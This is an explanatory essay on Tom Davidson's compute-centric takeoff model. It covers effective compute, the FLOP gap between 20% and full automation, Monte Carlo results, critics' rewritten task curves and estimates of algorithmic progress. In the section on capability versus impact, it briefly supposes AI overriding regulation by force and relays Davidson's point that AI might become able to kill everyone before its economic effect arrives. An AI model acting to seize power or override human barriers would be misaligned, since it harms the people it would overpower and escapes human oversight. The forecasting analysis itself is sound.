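# Objections to effective compute as the driver of task automation

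## The compute-centric model and what can change its interval

Effective compute measures how much useful computation goes into training an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It is the number of physical computing operations in a training run, the process by which a system learns from data or practice, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use those operations. Some forecasts of AI progress assume that this quantity alone determines which tasks AI can do. In these forecasts, AI can do more tasks as effective compute rises, and at some level it can do all the cognitive work that people do.

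The best-known forecast of this kind is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from economically important to able to do everything. Davidson extended Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional). Cotra forecast when AGI would arrive, while Davidson estimated how many years would pass between AI being able to take over 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to take over 100%. His median estimate was about three years.

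Davidson himself listed many of the objections to the model. Training data may run short. The hardest tasks may need algorithms that nobody has invented. AI may stay too unreliable to work unsupervised, and firms may take years to fit it into their work. Most of these seem like reasons to expect a longer wait for full automation. Whether they would also lengthen the model's three-year interval depends on how the model works.

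### Effective compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A raw count of FLOP does not account for improvements in algorithms, which let the same number of operations train a better system. Davidson therefore measures a training run by its effective compute, the number of FLOP that someone using 2020 algorithms would have needed to train an equally capable system. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms does the work of ten with 2020 algorithms, as in Davidson's illustration, then a run of 1e25 physical FLOP counts as 1e26 effective FLOP.

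For the largest training run at any given date, three quantities multiply together:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020, and FLOP per dollar measures hardware performance for its price. Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and software, so their growth rates add. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) has a worked example in which spending grows at 30% a year and FLOP per dollar and software each grow at 40%, for a total of 110%. These rates compound continuously, so effective compute triples every year, which is a little under half an order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten). Going from a run of 1e30 to a run of 1e36 effective FLOP, or 6 OOMs, would then take about 13 years.

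In the formula, a tenfold gain from better algorithms counts exactly as much as a tenfold increase in spending, which matters for nearly every objection. Davidson models all algorithmic progress this way, as a reduction in the computation required for an AI of a given ability.

### Tasks, and the word "readily"

The other side of the model is the work to be automated. Davidson counts as a cognitive task any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding second by second what to do with the wrench, but not turning it. He weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020, so a task that occupies millions of well-paid people counts for far more than one that occupies a few. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour,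 so 20% of cognitive tasks are worth something like $10 trillion a year. He concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as automated driving could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

Each task has a training requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can perform it. Once the largest training run exceeds that requirement, AI can readily perform the task. Davidson uses "readily" to mean that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change their workflows so that AI does the work in practice, and that they could finish those changes within one year if they made them a priority.

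Suppose an AI can write a good presentation from a plan in exactly the right format, but no one in the office produces plans in that format. Under the definition, the task counts only if the firm could profitably close that gap within a year, however well the AI performs in a demonstration. The firm does not need to have already made the changes.

Davidson says AI could readily *automate* a task only if there is also enough computing power to run copies for everyone now doing the work. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, the AI copies together must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. This condition rarely limits automation in the model, because training a system takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so anyone with enough computing power to train a system can usually run many copies. On Davidson's best-guess figures, there would be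 enough computing power for around 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time anyone trained it. Adding the condition changes the results by less than a year in most cases.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to readily perform all cognitive tasks would take 1e36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and that 1e32 would be enough for 20% of them. The ratio between these two requirements, here 10,000 or 4 OOMs, is the effective FLOP gap. The largest training run that Davidson knew of in mid-2022 used about 3e24 FLOP. He got the 1e36 figure by taking Cotra's median estimate for AI that transforms the economy, 1e35, and adding one OOM because performing every cognitive task is a harder test. He draws a smooth curve between the two requirements and below the lower one, on which each further OOM brings more tasks within reach than the last.

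The evidence for a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) is mixed. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models, and the spread in difficulty among language benchmarks both suggest about 5 OOMs, while comparisons of brain size with ability, among people and between species, suggest 1 to 3. The gap could be smaller because automating only part of a job is difficult, and AI may have to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it can readily do a piece of it. The gap would exceed 5 OOMs if the hardest tasks require training on problems that last weeks or months.

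Davidson settles on 4 and regards anything from 1 to 8 as plausible. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post that explains the model to lay readers, calls these considerations "hand-wavy", which seems fair. The figure from human brains, for example, extrapolates from the finding that a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points to a brain ten times the size, far outside any data. Brain comparisons also put ability on a single scale, even though a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and a person with an IQ of 45 cannot.

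The gap also depends on the upper anchor. If AGI needed only 1e30 effective FLOP, there would be little room between what AI could do in 2022 and AGI, and Davidson would guess a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs. If AGI needed 1e38 or more, he would guess 5 to 6. On this reasoning, a forecaster who thinks AGI is hard to build should also expect a longer interval.

### From the gap to a number of years

The simplest version of the calculation divides the gap in effective compute by the speed at which effective compute grows. Davidson expects investors and governments at some point to "wake up" to what AI is worth, and in his best-guess scenario this happens when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. He assumes that world spending on chips then doubles about every three years. He also assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles about every three years, and faster later on, while software doubles every 2.2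 years. The software rate is deliberately cautious. It is half the measured rate of progress in image recognition, because researchers get quicker feedback on an established benchmark than on something no one has built before.

Effective compute also grows when the largest training run uses a larger share of the world's chips. That share is small and can rise quickly, but only until it reaches some practical ceiling. In Davidson's model, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and about 0.4 afterwards. The average over a gap of 4 OOMs is roughly 0.5 a year, so crossing the gap takes about 8 years.

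Because the easy growth comes first, narrowing the gap shortens the time more than proportionally. Davidson estimates that a gap of 2 OOMs would take 2 to 3 years to close, with about one OOM coming from the rising share of chips. At a steady 0.5 OOMs a year, it would take 4 years. This effect is the main way the model produces very short intervals.

The Full Takeoff Model replaces the long division with a simulation that advances in small time steps. At each step, the program works out the effective compute of the largest run and reads off the curve how many tasks AI can do. It then calculates how much software, FLOP per dollar and spending rise during that step, given the people and AI working on them, and uses the new totals in the next step. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthens the best-guess crossing to about 12 years in the version for Open Philanthropy and 14 in an appendix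 to the full report. Letting AI take over part of the research that improves algorithms and chips then cuts it to about 5 years, making the crossing some 2.5 times as fast.

These inputs are all uncertain, so Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range between conservative and aggressive values. He redrew combinations that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, since AI revenues in 2022 were plainly too low for that. This removed many of the cases with wide gaps and low requirements, and the median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3. In some draws, AI research was also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI was already speeding up its own development by the time it could do 20% of ordinary work.

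Both effects shorten the interval. Its median is 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for AGI from about 1e36 to about 1e31 effective FLOP, the median interval fell to 1.7 years. He found that the AGI requirement and the size of the gap were the two inputs that mattered most.

The three-year figure is therefore less informative than it seems. It is the middle of a distribution that runs from a few months to more than a decade, and its most important inputs are guesses. Davidson calls the investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The model is still useful for assessing objections, because a claim about data or workflows changes the interval only if it changes the gap or the speed of crossing it.

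### What the model takes for granted

Behind the arithmetic sit a few premises, and the objections mostly attack one or another of them.

In the model, effective compute alone determines which tasks AI can do. Software and computing power are the only inputs to AI development, so data and the simulated settings in which an AI can practise a task do not appear separately. If automating a task requires a kind of data that nobody has collected, more FLOP will bring its automation closer in the model but may not do so in reality. Davidson acknowledges the omission and suggests that a fuller model might have a joint gap that developers could cross with better data or more compute. He does not claim to know how this would change the result. It could slow or speed up the crossing, depending on how quickly developers could gather good data.

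The model also treats training requirements as fixed and spreads them smoothly over the gap. A task that requires 1e34 effective FLOP requires that much whether or not firms have already automated the tasks around it. Davidson doubts that requirements are fixed, because automating one step of a process tends to standardise the steps next to it, which makes them easier to automate. He thinks correcting for this would make both very short and very long intervals less likely. A sudden leap to 100% would be harder with few neighbouring tasks automated, and over a long interval the growing number of automated neighbours would make the remaining tasks easier. If ability came in jumps instead of smoothly, AI could cross even a wide gap almost at once.

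The model also assumes that some quantity of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had been given two to five years to experiment with it. Later ideas only reduce the compute required. Anyone who thinks the methods of 2020 lacked something essential, so that no amount of compute would have been enough, rejects the scale on which Davidson measures everything else.

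Finally, the simulation assumes no delay between training a system and putting it to work, or before workers find other things to do once AI has taken over part of their job. The word "readily" partly addresses this, since it requires that firms could adapt within a year. It does not account for adjustments that take longer, or for firms that could adapt but do not.

Davidson lists high-quality data and environments, the need for new algorithmic paradigms, and delays in deployment and in moving workers as "unmodelled bottlenecks" among the strongest points for a slow takeoff. He and his critics agree on much of the list, but they have mostly not settled how each item would affect the interval.

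### A later date and a longer interval

Two dates define the interval: a start, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and an end, when it could readily automate all of them. An obstacle can delay either date or both. The interval changes by the difference:

change in interval = delay to the end date − delay to the start date

The toy calculation makes this concrete. Its baseline is 8 years, and the delays below are invented for illustration.

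| Delay to the start | Delay to the end | Interval | An obstacle of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 8 years | the baseline |
| 3 years | 3 years | 8 years | holds back all AI progress alike |
| 3 years | 1 year | 6 years | weighs mostly on early, weaker AI |
| none | 3 years | 11 years | affects only the hardest tasks |

People arguing about AI forecasts tend to miss the second row. Suppose a shortage of some input slows the whole field, so that every milestone arrives three years late. Full automation comes three years later than predicted, but the time between partial and full automation is unchanged. In the third row, full automation comes a year late, yet the interval shrinks by two years because partial automation is delayed by three. Showing that AI will arrive late therefore does not by itself show that the move from partial to full automation will be slow.

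The *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, which its author presented to Davidson and then published with his encouragement, offers five arguments for extending the model's median timelines. These arguments bear on when AGI arrives. To draw a conclusion about the interval from one of them, one would also have to know how far it moves the 20% milestone.

In Davidson's results, a change that shortens the interval can also delay AGI. If the requirement for AGI stays at 1e36 effective FLOP and the gap narrows from 4 OOMs to 2, the requirement for 20% of tasks rises from 1e32 to 1e34. AI that can do 20% of tasks then arrives years later, and the interval is shorter because a smaller increase in effective compute remains. AGI also arrives later, because moderately capable AI starts helping to improve chips and algorithms later. In Davidson's terms, narrowing the gap is "aggressive"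 for the speed of takeoff and "conservative" for its date.

The example also shows that the two delays are rarely independent. In the full simulation, anything that makes early AI less useful slows the research that leads to later AI, so part of any delay at the start carries over to the end. How much carries over depends on how much AI is already speeding up its own development. The subtraction still holds as long as the delay to the end date includes the part carried over.

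The second row of the table needs a similar qualification. An obstacle that raised every training requirement by the same number of OOMs would leave the gap unchanged, but it could still lengthen the 8-year interval. The 8-year figure depends partly on developers having room to devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. If the higher requirements meant that developers had used up that room before the 20% milestone, they would have to cross all 4 OOMs at the slower pace of 0.4 a year, and the toy interval would become 10 years.

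An objection's effect on the interval therefore depends on which tasks it affects. A difficulty specific to the last tasks, such as working unattended on a project for months, would mainly delay the end date and lengthen the interval. A difficulty specific to early systems, such as needing many people to set them up, would mainly delay the start. For example, Davidson argues that if weaker AI takes longer to deploy than stronger AI, the lag delays the start more than the end and makes takeoff faster.

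If an obstacle is permanent, full automation has no end date, so there is no interval to calculate. The Monte Carlo results include only the simulations in which full automation arrives by 2100, which excludes at least a tenth of them. An obstacle severe enough to delay full automation beyond 2100 would remove the affected simulations from the results without lengthening the median interval. The forecast's percentiles therefore cannot reflect the view that AI of the present kind will never do everything.

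### What AI could do and what it does

The interval runs between the dates when AI *could* readily automate 20% and 100% of tasks, so it is a capability interval. An impact interval runs between dates when AI has actually had some effect. Davidson measures impact by world output, for example by the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5%, well above the recent 3%, to 20%.

The capability interval and the impact interval need not be similar in length. In the full report, Davidson imagines capabilities rising quickly while regulation and safety concerns keep AI out of most of the economy, with these barriers giving way over several decades. The capability interval is then short and the impact interval long. He also imagines adoption delays shrinking as AI improves, so that strong systems spread much faster than weak ones did and the impact interval is the shorter one. In the extreme version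 of this second scenario, regulation keeps AI's economic effect near zero until AI overrides the barriers by force.

Physical limits also keep world output from tracking AI's abilities, so output might plateau while those abilities are still improving fast. The model leaves out robots, and building a house takes land and machinery that cognitive work can't replace. Davidson guesses that if unlimited AI did all cognitive work but there were no extra equipment, world output would rise only about fourfold, or sixfold by another of his estimates.

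On balance, Davidson expects AI's impact to take off more slowly than its capabilities, though most of the impact might arrive rather suddenly once AI exceeds human ability. He also warns against measuring from an impact date to a capability date, such as from when AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to the economy to when AI could kill everyone if it "wanted" to. Slow adoption delays the first date but not the second, so he expects this period to be many years shorter than the model suggests. He thinks it could even be negative, with the dangerous ability arriving before the economic effect.

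Objections about slow adoption apply mainly to the impact interval. If companies take ten years to reorganise their work around AI, its effects will take longer to become visible everywhere, and the impact interval may lengthen a great deal. The capability interval will not change unless slow adoption also slows AI development, by reducing the revenue available to invest or delaying the use of AI in research and chip-making. Davidson does not expect long lags in those two fields. Neither deals directly with customers, so regulation and public distrust should affect them less.

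### Davidson's own correction

After reviewing the simulation's limitations, Davidson adjusted its results by eye to reach his final view. He lengthened the interval by about 30% in general to account for delays in deploying AI within AI research, the time workers take to move to new tasks, and tedious parts of building AI that the model leaves out, such as gathering data. He also added about 10 percentage points to the probability of an interval under one year, mostly because AI's abilities might cross a wide gap in a single jump. In the full report, he estimates about a 6% chance of a jump near the human range equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. He based this on how often such jumps occurred in past technologies, then reduced the estimate heavily.

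| Percentile | Monte Carlo (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

Davidson's doubts about his model hardly change the median. The 30% stretch alone would have raised it from 2.9 years to about 3.8, but the added weight on very short intervals pulls it back down. The 80th percentile rises by almost exactly 30%, from 7.6 years to about 9.9, and higher percentiles rise by more. The distribution is therefore wider around nearly the same centre, and comparing only the medians would hide the effect of his doubts.

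Davidson's correction allows for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as holding systems back for more than six months for fear of catastrophe. The 30% is a single figure covering deployment, workers and data, and Davidson does not say how much of it is due to each, or how much of the delay falls before the 20% milestone.

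## Whether one number can order all tasks by difficulty

Davidson's 30% correction covers deployment, workers and data, but not the model's central curve, which gives every cognitive task a fixed place on a single scale of effective compute and spreads the tasks smoothly along it. If tasks have no fixed places, or are distributed differently along the scale, the three-year interval could be wrong even if every growth rate in the model is right.

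The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates the idea with the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of water slowly flooding a landscape. Each patch of land is a task. Its area is the task's economic weight, and its height is the task's training requirement. The water level is the largest training run so far. The effective FLOP gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering 20% of the land to covering all of it. In this picture, each patch has a fixed height and the water level is the same everywhere.

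### The curve in the code

The Full Takeoff Model derives the compute requirement for every share of tasks from two inputs, the requirement for 100% of tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%. Its code divides the gap, in OOMs, into seven equal steps. The 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 0% points are 4, 7, 8.5, 9.5 and 10.5 steps below the 100% point, and straight lines on a logarithmic scale join them. With Davidson's best guesses of 1e36 FLOP and 4 OOMs, each step is a factor of about 3.7.

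The table gives each requirement as a power of ten, so 32 means 1e32 FLOP. The last two columns raise the requirement for full automation to 1e39 and keep the 20% requirement at 1e32. The rewritten curve in the final column comes from a critic of the model.

| Share of tasks | Davidson's best guess | Davidson's curve, last tasks harder | Rewritten curve, last tasks harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
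| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

In the best-guess column, an extra order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute makes about 9% of tasks automatable at the bottom of the curve and about 22% at the top. Automating the final 5% of tasks takes only 0.23 OOMs, or less than six months at the average pace of 0.5 OOMs a year. The curve therefore has no long tail of tasks that are much harder to automate, and a user of the model can't add one without changing the code.

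In Davidson's code, going from almost no tasks to 20% takes half as many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute as going from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guess was that the two stretches are about equal, or that the lower one is longer. But if AGI needed only 1e30 FLOP and both stretches were 4 OOMs, AI could have done 1% of tasks after a training run of about 1e22 FLOP. Developers had already passed 1e24 by 2022, yet AI revenues were far below the $500 billion a year that 1% of tasks would be worth. Davidson shortened the lower stretch so that users could enter a wide gap between 20% and 100% without this contradiction.

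### A harder last stretch

Because one gap sets the spacing of the whole curve, changing the estimate for the hardest tasks also changes the estimates for the easiest ones. Suppose someone comes to think that the last tasks need far more training by trial and error, which can take a lot of compute. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 2e23 FLOP to train, while GPT-1, an early language model of similar size, took about 1e19. This person raises the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 1e39 and leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged.

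That reasoning doesn't imply that drafting an email is easier to automate. But in the model, the requirement for 5% of tasks falls more than tenfold, from 1e30.6 to 1e29.5, and AI reaches 6% automation, the point at which investors "wake up", about 2.5 years sooner. This can happen even when both anchors rise. Starting from the settings preferred by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic raised the full requirement from 3e29 to 1e33 and widened the gap from 2 OOMs to 5. The 20% requirement rose about threefold, and the wake-up still came earlier.

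The critic's rewritten curve removes this link. It sets the requirements for automating less than 20% of tasks as fixed fractions of the 20% requirement (about 14% of it for 10% of tasks, 4% for 5% of tasks, and 1% at the bottom), and it makes the 50% requirement a weighted average of the 20% and 100% requirements. With Davidson's best guesses as inputs, it gives almost exactly his curve, but the two differ when the inputs change. The critic ran both curves on two scenarios.

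In the first story, the last tasks are 3 orders of magnitude harder, as above. The interval grows from about 5 years in the best-guess simulation to about 8.6 years on Davidson's curve and 11 on the rewritten one. On Davidson's curve, the earlier wake-up brings in money sooner, which offsets part of the extra difficulty.

The second story assumes that about 1e32 FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and that a small algorithmic trick, such as prompting a model to reason in steps, then automates the rest. The gap between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and for all of them almost vanishes. On Davidson's curve, the early tasks also cluster near 1e32 FLOP, so the wake-up comes 3 years later than in the best guess, AGI comes a little over a year earlier, and the interval between them is just over nine months. On the rewritten curve, the wake-up does not move and AGI comes 3.4 years earlier, but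 the interval is only 0.1 years longer than on Davidson's curve.

The shape of the lower curve matters a good deal for dates and less for the interval. It made almost no difference to the interval when the gap collapsed, and a difference of about a quarter when the last stretch grew. Part of that quarter may come from the rewrite. In the table, the rewrite's 50% requirement rises a thousandfold with the top of the curve, while Davidson's rises about twentyfold, and the critic gave no independent reason for tying the middle so tightly to the top. Davidson also has a fair reply to the rewrite as a whole, which the critic passes on. If tasks are bunched together above 20%, one would expect them to be somewhat more bunched below it too.

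### Slower takeoff and earlier AGI

Davidson relies on the same link in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where he argues that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier. If the gap between useful AI and AGI is wider, useful AI arrives sooner, attracts money and speeds up research. He thinks the post's conclusions hold even for readers who reject the framework.

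The critic accepts that this follows from the model but denies that it tells us much about the world. Davidson gets the result by changing the gap while holding every other input fixed. In reality, whatever makes takeoff slow may also delay AGI. For example, if organisations find it hard to use AI on the harder tasks, AI that does one part of a research project may also be a poor substitute for the people who do the rest. Costly integration might also leave demand only for models that are cheap to run, so developers could not make up for a smaller training run by using more computation to run the model.

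The critic made three linked changes to Davidson's own model. They widened the gap from 4 OOMs to 7, lowered the setting for how well automated research work can replace human research work from −0.5 to −1.25, and removed the trade-off between computation in training and computation in use. Takeoff became slower and AGI came later. The critic admits the example is hand-picked, but a general claim that slower takeoff means earlier AGI needs an argument that such links are weak, and Davidson does not give one. The mechanism he describes is still real, though whether it outweighs the delays depends on why takeoff is slow.

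Davidson thinks takeoff will not last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. AI progress is already fast and should get faster once AI can do 20% of tasks. If ten years of that progress were not enough to get from there to AGI, AGI would have to be much harder to develop than AI at the 20% level. He also thought that AI in 2023, with revenues under $100 billion a year, was still far from 20%, so in that case AGI would have to be very hard to develop.

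Each step of this argument measures difficulty in effective compute. The critic imagines a world where AI automates the easy tasks quickly, but there is too little good data to automate the rest. Investors lose interest, and the interval stretches past ten years even though AGI doesn't require an enormous amount of compute. Davidson's claim rules out this world only if compute is the sole obstacle, which the critic disputes.

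### Measuring algorithms by their results

Nobody can measure effective compute directly. Researchers can estimate the physical operations in a training run, but they must infer the algorithms' efficiency from what the trained system can do. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual method. For any one algorithm, capability plotted against training compute forms a rising line. A better algorithm shifts the line left, so the same capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain.

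Suppose a company trains a better model without using more physical compute. Under this method, that counts as an improvement in software and therefore a rise in effective compute. Effective compute then rises by definition whenever AI gets better, so the claim that it drives capability cannot be wrong.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 244 million times in a year. Epoch AI presents this figure as absurd and doubts that the difference between the two models reflects real software progress. It also estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. A defender of the effective compute model can attribute the whole improvement to software,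 but the same explanation would fit any other pair of models, and a forecast of chip spending would not have helped anyone predict the result.

The claim becomes meaningful again if researchers measure efficiency on one set of tasks and use it to predict results on others. Davidson does this. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, while research effort in the field grew by about 20% a year. He infers that algorithmic efficiency doubled about 2.5 times for each doubling of cumulative effort, then halves this to be cautious, giving 1.25. Using 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years and shorten takeoff.

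It is an advantage that the forecast can then be proved wrong, but it assumes that progress in image recognition resembles progress in everything else. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of Davidson's reviewers suggested starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with the following decade. The reviewer conceded that this test would be easy to pass, since Davidson had probably fitted some of the inputs to that decade.

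Later estimates of software progress are mostly much higher than Davidson's, and they vary widely. The most widely used, from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In December 2025 Epoch AI researchers estimated a sixfold annual fall, with a range of 2 to 50 times across families of models. The Epoch essay's author, who worked on both estimates, now guesses 10 times a year for all stages of training combined, with the same range. He reports a criticism that his statistical method could overstate the growth rate as much as ninefold, and calls it potentially "devastating".

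The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability on a combined index of benchmarks, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median rate of progress across these lines is 16× a year, and a weighted average is 60×. The author expects 20× over the next year, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

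In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same.

The following table converts the central figures into OOMs a year and works out how long software alone would take to add 4 OOMs.

| Estimate | Gain per year | OOMs per year | Years to add 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's assumption after wake-up | 1.4 times | 0.14 | 29 |
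| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6 times | 0.20 | 20 |
| Epoch AI, pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 0.48 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 times | 1.0 | 4 |
| MIRI, catch-up | 16 to 60 times | 1.2 to 1.8 | 2 to 3 |

The bottom row is the wrong input for Davidson's model because it measures catch-up progress, the falling cost of reaching a level that someone has already reached. Part of that progress comes from training small models on the output of large ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and needed about 3% of the compute. Such copying does not help anyone pass the original, and the interval depends on how fast the best models improve. Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates near 3 or 4 times a year. One follows the compute needed to reach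 a set performance, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and one comes from falling prices.

Assuming faster software progress also places today's AI further along the curve. Take a hypothetical training run of 1e26 physical FLOP in 2026. If software has improved threefold a year since 2020, the run counts as about 7e28 effective FLOP, below the bottom of Davidson's best-guess curve. If software has improved tenfold a year, it counts as 1e32, exactly his requirement for 20% of cognitive tasks. Anyone who adopts the tenfold figure must either accept that the interval has already begun or raise the requirements. Raising them all by the same factor keeps the gap at 4 OOMs, which AI would cross in under four years. But if the tenfold figure is high because developers improved performance on the benchmarks more than on other work, then tasks outside the benchmarks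 now require more effective compute, and the gap has widened.

### Software gains that grow with scale

In the formula for effective compute, a better algorithm multiplies every training run by the same number. There is now good evidence that some algorithms help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson's reviewer raised the point early, comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. In experiments the reviewer cites, the transformer's advantage began at about 3.5e18 FLOP and grew roughly as compute to the power 0.18. At that rate, the advantage grows about 150-fold between 1e24 and 1e36 FLOP, which a constant multiplier would miss. The reviewer thought three more such breakthroughs might come before AGI, which together could make a forecast too low by a factor of several million.

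Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, then tested where the measured gains had come from. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. The estimate of threefold yearly progress implies a total gain of 22,000 times over that period, but the innovations they removed accounted for less than a factor of 10 at small scale, and others from the literature for less than another 10. When they trained at several scales, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 times at 1e15 FLOP to 26 times at 3e16. Extending the trend to 1e23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, which would account for most of the estimated gain. Their largest runs used about 1e18 FLOP, so this total depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds the argument persuasive and the extrapolation heroic, which seems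 right.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one algorithm might be worth a factor of 2 at 1e15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 1e25, so no single number describes how good it is. The effect on the interval depends on physical compute. While developers keep building larger runs, each tenfold increase brings some extra efficiency, so they cross the gap faster than the formula predicts. On the reviewer's exponent, 4 OOMs of additional physical compute would add about 0.7 OOMs of software gain for each such algorithmic breakthrough. If spending on chips stalls, that part of software progress stalls too, and the interval lengthens by more than the lost chips alone would explain.

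### One general ability or many

The strongest case for a single scale comes from comparing AI systems with one another, since a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. This regularity lets Epoch AI condense many results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the Epoch essay offers as a possible measure of capability to plot against compute. If there were no general ability, the index would be an average of unrelated things.

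But the correlation between models doesn't show how much more effective compute one task needs than another, which is what Davidson's curve describes. Similarly, in a school where pupils who are good at one subject are good at all of them, some exam questions can still be far harder than others, and you can't tell from the pupils' marks how many more years of study the hardest question needs. Correlations are also easy to find when nearly every new model is better than the last at nearly everything.

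Benchmarks also understate the spread between tasks, because researchers choose ones that challenge current systems and drop those that are far too hard. Davidson allows for this in adjusting an estimate by Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's language models and found 4 to 5 OOMs between the first benchmark to pass 90% and the last. Davidson reduced this to about 3 to account for more efficient ways of scaling, then added 2 because paid work is more varied than language tests. The added 2 OOMs are a judgement, and they make up 40% of the resulting 5.

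The reviewer objected to much of the other evidence for the gap, including the evidence from Go. Davidson calculated that 1 to 3 OOMs of compute separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. But only the very best players can make a living from Go, and the range of skill within one game does not show how much harder another job is. AI has passed the best humans in some fields and hardly started in others. The reviewer also said that comparisons of brains or IQ give a minimum for the gap, and that several minimums should not be averaged. If one line of evidence implies at least 2 OOMs and another at least 5, the gap is at least 5.

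The reviewer suggests placing tasks on two axes, one for the intelligence a person needs and one for how hard the task is for machines relative to people. Automation then has to advance along both, which takes longer than advancing along one. If language tasks alone span more than 4 OOMs, and tasks learned by trial and error need another 4, the easiest language task and the hardest trial-and-error task could be more than 8 OOMs apart. That would affect the interval only if the economy needs both kinds of task.

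Results from 2026 fit the two-axis view. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that few professional mathematicians could do well on. In June, the full completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done on an ordinary computer, was 20.6%. The dates and systems differ, and neither test is weighted by economic value. Even so, most office workers would find the OSWorld tasks far easier, so a scale of human difficulty is a poor guide to what AI will do next.

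Davidson's scale can accommodate this because it measures difficulty for AI, which may put tasks in any order. The scale is harder to defend if the order depends on what developers choose to work on. Davidson lists specialised designs and training, which people build for some tasks and not others, among the reasons AI is better at some things. If a company can make accounting easier for AI than law by focusing on it, neither task has a fixed height on the scale. Developers will tend to start with valuable tasks, which brings the 20% date forward. The effect on the end date is less clear, because developers can turn to the neglected tasks later, and how quickly they can automate those depends on whether the same methods work on them.

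### Tasks that do not exist yet

The model fixes its list of tasks and their weights in 2020. But new kinds of work keep appearing, so AI that could do everything people did in 2020 might not be able to do everything they do by the time it arrives. Davidson accepts that this objection has some force, though he replies that new work mostly uses old kinds of task in new ways. In the model, tasks that AI has taken over become a smaller part of the economy and the remaining ones a larger part, as farming shrank when machines made food cheap. An apparently new job can therefore count as growth in the tasks that AI still cannot do. A user who expects many such jobs can make the automated tasks lose importance faster and include the new tasks in the requirement for AGI.

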